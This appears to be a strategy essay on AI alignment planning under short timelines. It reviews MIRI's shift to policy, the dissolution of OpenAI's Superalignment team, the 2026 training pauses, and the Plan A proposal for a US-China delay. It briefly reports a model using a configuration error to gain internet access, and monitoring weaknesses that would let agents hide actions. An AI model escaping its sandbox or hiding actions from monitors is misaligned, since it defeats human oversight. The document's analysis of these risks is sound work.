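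Experts' expectations aren't a safe substitute, since Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. A small group can get better signals from its own work. It could keep 20 tasks from past projects, give them to the best available AI agent every quarter, and count how many results it would have accepted from a colleague. This takes a few days, and no company can redact the results. The agents will eventually complete all 20 tasks, so the group has to keep adding harder ones. The group will learn when to start giving AI part of its research, but not when AI will be able to take over.

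### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, gave up its main research programme before it had another plan. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI spent the next two years looking for alternatives, and in 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and communication over research.

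MIRI's theory of change for alignment research depended on finishing in time. According to Stewart (2024), in MIRI's newsletter, the organisation had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment before it was too late, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI. The pessimism came partly from its researchers' view that the field had made very little progress on a very hard problem. In an autumn 2023 poll, their median estimate was nine years until AGI, which is long enough for many projects. Someone who accepts that estimate but thinks the problem is easier could carry on with research.

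One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength. They expected more impact over the next one to three years from convincing AI companies and academics than from hoping for regulation. In June 2024 the team working on agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, left to continue independently. One outsider first thought this was a serious mistake, because AI might soon be able to help with such research, but later decided that the team would do better away from an organisation with little hope for its work.

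MIRI's new approach has reached more people. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in 2025, and some members of the US Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking. But MIRI (2025) acknowledged that it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action", and it still needed someone to measure which of its messages worked. Its fundraiser that winter brought in $3.4 million of a $6 million target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that two further gifts, of $10 million and $2.9 million, then helped to roughly triple its reserves. In mid-2026 MIRI published a sample treaty for a global halt.

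Donors' support shows that they believe in the new plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is working. The plan's weakest step is now government action, which MIRI controls even less than it controlled its research. A policy group needs stopping rules as much as a laboratory does. For instance, it might change its approach if no government has proposed talks on a halt by a set date.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

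OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. The company publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

The supply of computing power was the link that broke. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to its share and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The first reading would have given the team four times as much computing power as the second. OpenAI could also have left most of the computing power until the last year without technically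 breaking its promise.

The team also depended heavily on Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike. He stopped working at OpenAI after he joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more chips. Five of them thought the shortage worsened after the dispute, while another said it had existed from the start.

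When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and described an approach that relied more on testing current models than on theories about future ones. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI could also have closed the team because it had come to believe in a different theory of change, but that doesn't explain why it had withheld the chips in the preceding months.

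Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, had left by August 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he is still trying to build AI that can do alignment research. The idea survived because he could take it to another company. MIRI's theorists similarly kept working after their employer had lost hope. Reviewers should therefore ask whether a failing project should end or move to another organization.

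Superalignment's four years would have ended in July 2027, but its leaders could have spotted the problem within months if the promise had specified an amount of computing time for each quarter. A small group that relies on a developer's chips, data or staff can also ask for quarterly amounts, and agree to change its plan if it receives less than half of what it was promised two quarters in a row.

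### Arrival dates that people can change

Developers and governments partly decide when transformative AI arrives, so a review should cover what they have done as well as what forecasters expect. Suppose a project takes three years, and AI has a 10% chance of arriving within one year and a 30% chance within three. The project has a 70% chance of finishing in time. With a two-year delay to AI, the project is too late only if AI would otherwise have arrived within one year, so its chance of finishing in time rises to 90% and its expected value increases by more than a quarter.

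A delay that may not happen helps much less. A 15% chance of the two-year delay raises the project's chance of finishing in time to only 73%, which doesn't justify choosing a slower project.

The pauses of 2026 were far too short to have this effect. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said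 it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The September pause may have made training safer, but it lasted less than two weeks.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and gain "an extra year or two". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter asking for something similar, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), and several rival chief executives supported him. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) recounts that President Trump did not support him, saying that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and that Vice President JD Vance compared companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. The White House accord that followed still committed developers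 to accept outside evaluators.

There is no sign yet that the extra time is coming. METR was inside Anthropic between August and October, so its finding that progress had doubled mostly covers the period before Amodei's call could have had an effect. But METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. A planner should keep the current arrival dates until a developer actually postpones a training run by months and an outsider can confirm it.

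### Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, is the most detailed proposal for a long delay. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but does not predict that this will happen.

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then track down existing chips and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. The forecasters think the governments could find 98.5% of these chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), companies then keep training better models under a limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s, they stop when the models are about as capable as the best human experts, keep these AIs under tight control, and use them for alignment research until people can trust them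 with more.

The plan avoids a longer delay because the agreement might not last. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that secretly kept the missing 1.5% of chips might produce a dangerous AI after a little over a decade, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train one too.

Cotra admires the plan's most radical element, which would make nearly all AI research public, but calls it "a very tall order". Companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. She expects a more limited system based on outside audits, which would give less assurance.

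Events since July have made the schedule harder to meet. The inspection technology would take one to two years to prepare, and the Plan A team now expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 unless someone slows it down. Governments would therefore need a cruder agreement first. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland and his colleagues called in November for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

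### Moving effort from alignment research to gaining time

The main reason to work on a delay is that it can help every alignment project at once. A delay is most valuable to people who doubt that research can succeed quickly. Mowshowitz hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) goes further and describes a halt as the only scenario its governance team examined that did not carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

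Christiano thinks developers should pause now, because slowing down later would be more painful. He fears that if a company built very powerful AI and then held it back, somebody would steal it (Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). He wants developers to use the pause to improve security and alignment. He also asks for better governance and risk management, so that companies can slow down when it matters most (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He still leads ARC's research, so he evidently doesn't think everyone should switch.

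How many people should switch depends on their chance of success. Suppose 1,000 researchers would together reduce the risk of an AI takeover by five percentage points, and this reduction grows with the square root of their number. If 100 of them leave to campaign for a two-year delay, the remaining 900 would reduce the risk by about 4.74 points. A delay would make their work about 29% more valuable, as in the three-year project above, so the campaign breaks even if it has about a 19% chance of producing the delay. At 10%, the 100 would do more good by staying in research. These numbers are invented and leave out the delay's other benefits, such as giving governments time to prepare.

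Given the political obstacles, 19% looks high for one campaign by 100 people, though much less so if they join a larger movement that is already close to succeeding. A delay can also do harm if careless developers catch up or if people spend the time waiting. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) says a slowdown should buy time to build checks against secret AI projects, independent tests of dangerous capabilities, and a shared system for reporting incidents. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat without a worldwide ban, but this is true only if nobody uses the time to make AI safer.

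Some technical work helps in both ways. Methods for verifying what a data centre is doing make an agreement easier to enforce, and a convincing demonstration of deception gives developers both a reason to pause and a problem to study. An engineer could move to such work without learning to lobby. A mathematician who is much better at theory than at anything else probably shouldn't move, unless the theory can't realistically be finished without a delay.

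### How reviews go wrong

Some groups change their plans with every new forecast. The AI Futures Project published new dates four times between December 2025 and November 2026. A group that lost six weeks to reorganising each time would have spent nearly half the year on it. Groups with this problem have many well-argued plans but no results that anyone uses.

Other groups never close a project. Project milestones slip at every review, and researchers redefine success slightly after each failure. If nobody can remember the last project the group ended, its reviews probably have no effect. A simple remedy is to end every project on a fixed date unless someone makes a fresh case for continuing it. A group can also change course without waiting for a crisis. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, substantially changed direction after its own disappointing results.

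Ord warned that groups can also lose credibility. The first sign is that journalists and officials repeat the named year without its probability, even before that year passes. One reader of Ord's essay worried that if 2027 is uneventful, the public will decide that the AI 2027 forecasters are always wrong. Another thought that people should warn about a serious early risk even if it is less than 50% likely. Ord's suggested wording for policymakers addresses both concerns by stating that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

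Christiano faces the same difficulty. He gives a one in three chance that AI capable of overthrowing a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. If no such AI exists by November 2027, the outcome he considered twice as likely will have happened, but people may remember only his warning.
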